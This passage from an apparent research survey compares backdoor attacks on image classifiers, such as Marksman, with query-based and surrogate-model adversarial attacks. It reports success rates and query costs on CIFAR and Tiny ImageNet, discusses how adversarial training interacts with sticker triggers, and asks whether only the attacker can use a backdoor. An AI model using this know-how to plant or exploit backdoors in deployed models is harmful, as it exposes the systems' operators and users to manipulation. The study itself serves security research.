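An attack that passes these controls needs no gradients or trial runs on the victim's model at test time, which is usually its most practical advantage over targeted adversarial examples. Without a backdoor, an attacker who cannot see the weights normally has to try inputs on the model. *STROKE* (2026) reports an attack that always reached the chosen class on CIFAR-10 while changing about 5% of the image's area, but it needed the model's confidence scores and an average of 186 queries per image. On CIFAR-100 it needed 1,551 queries and succeeded 80.8% of the time. A company can notice or limit queries on this scale, and an attacker standing at a guarded door could not make 186 attempts.

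This advantage is shrinking, because some adversarial patterns also work without queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes using CLIP, a public image-and-text model, to compute patterns that push many different images into a chosen class. The patterns succeeded 93.4% to 99.2% of the time on seven CIFAR-10 networks that the attacker had not trained.

| Attack | What the attacker needs at test time | Success on CIFAR-10 |
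|---|---|---|
| *STROKE* | Confidence scores and about 186 queries per image | 100% |
| *GuidedRay* | The assigned class and up to 5,000 queries per image | 91.1% |
| *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* | A pattern computed in advance | 93.4–99.2% |
| Marksman | The trigger generator | 100% |

The attacks change the image in different ways, so their success rates are not strictly comparable, but they differ more clearly in how consistently they work across target classes. On CIFAR-100, the CLIP patterns succeeded 95.3% of the time for one target class and 14.6% for another against the same kind of network. Marksman averaged 99.9% over all the classes of Tiny ImageNet, which has twice as many classes. For an attacker who needs one particular class, this reliability may matter more than saving queries.

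A backdoor can also survive defences against small perturbations, because the sticker that triggers it can exceed the bound used in adversarial training and still leave the object recognisable. Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training made a clean-label attack with a sticker trigger more effective, but Gao and colleagues stopped most of the backdoors they tested by combining two kinds of adversarial training.

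The last possible advantage is exclusivity, which means only the attacker can use the backdoor. A signature backdoor is provably exclusive, while Sun and colleagues' substitutes show that an ordinary patch backdoor is not. It is not known whether Marksman's backdoor is exclusive. Only the attacker holds the original generator, but anyone with the model's weights could freeze the classifier and train another generator against it. If that generator worked as well as the original, keeping the original secret would not stop others from using the backdoor.
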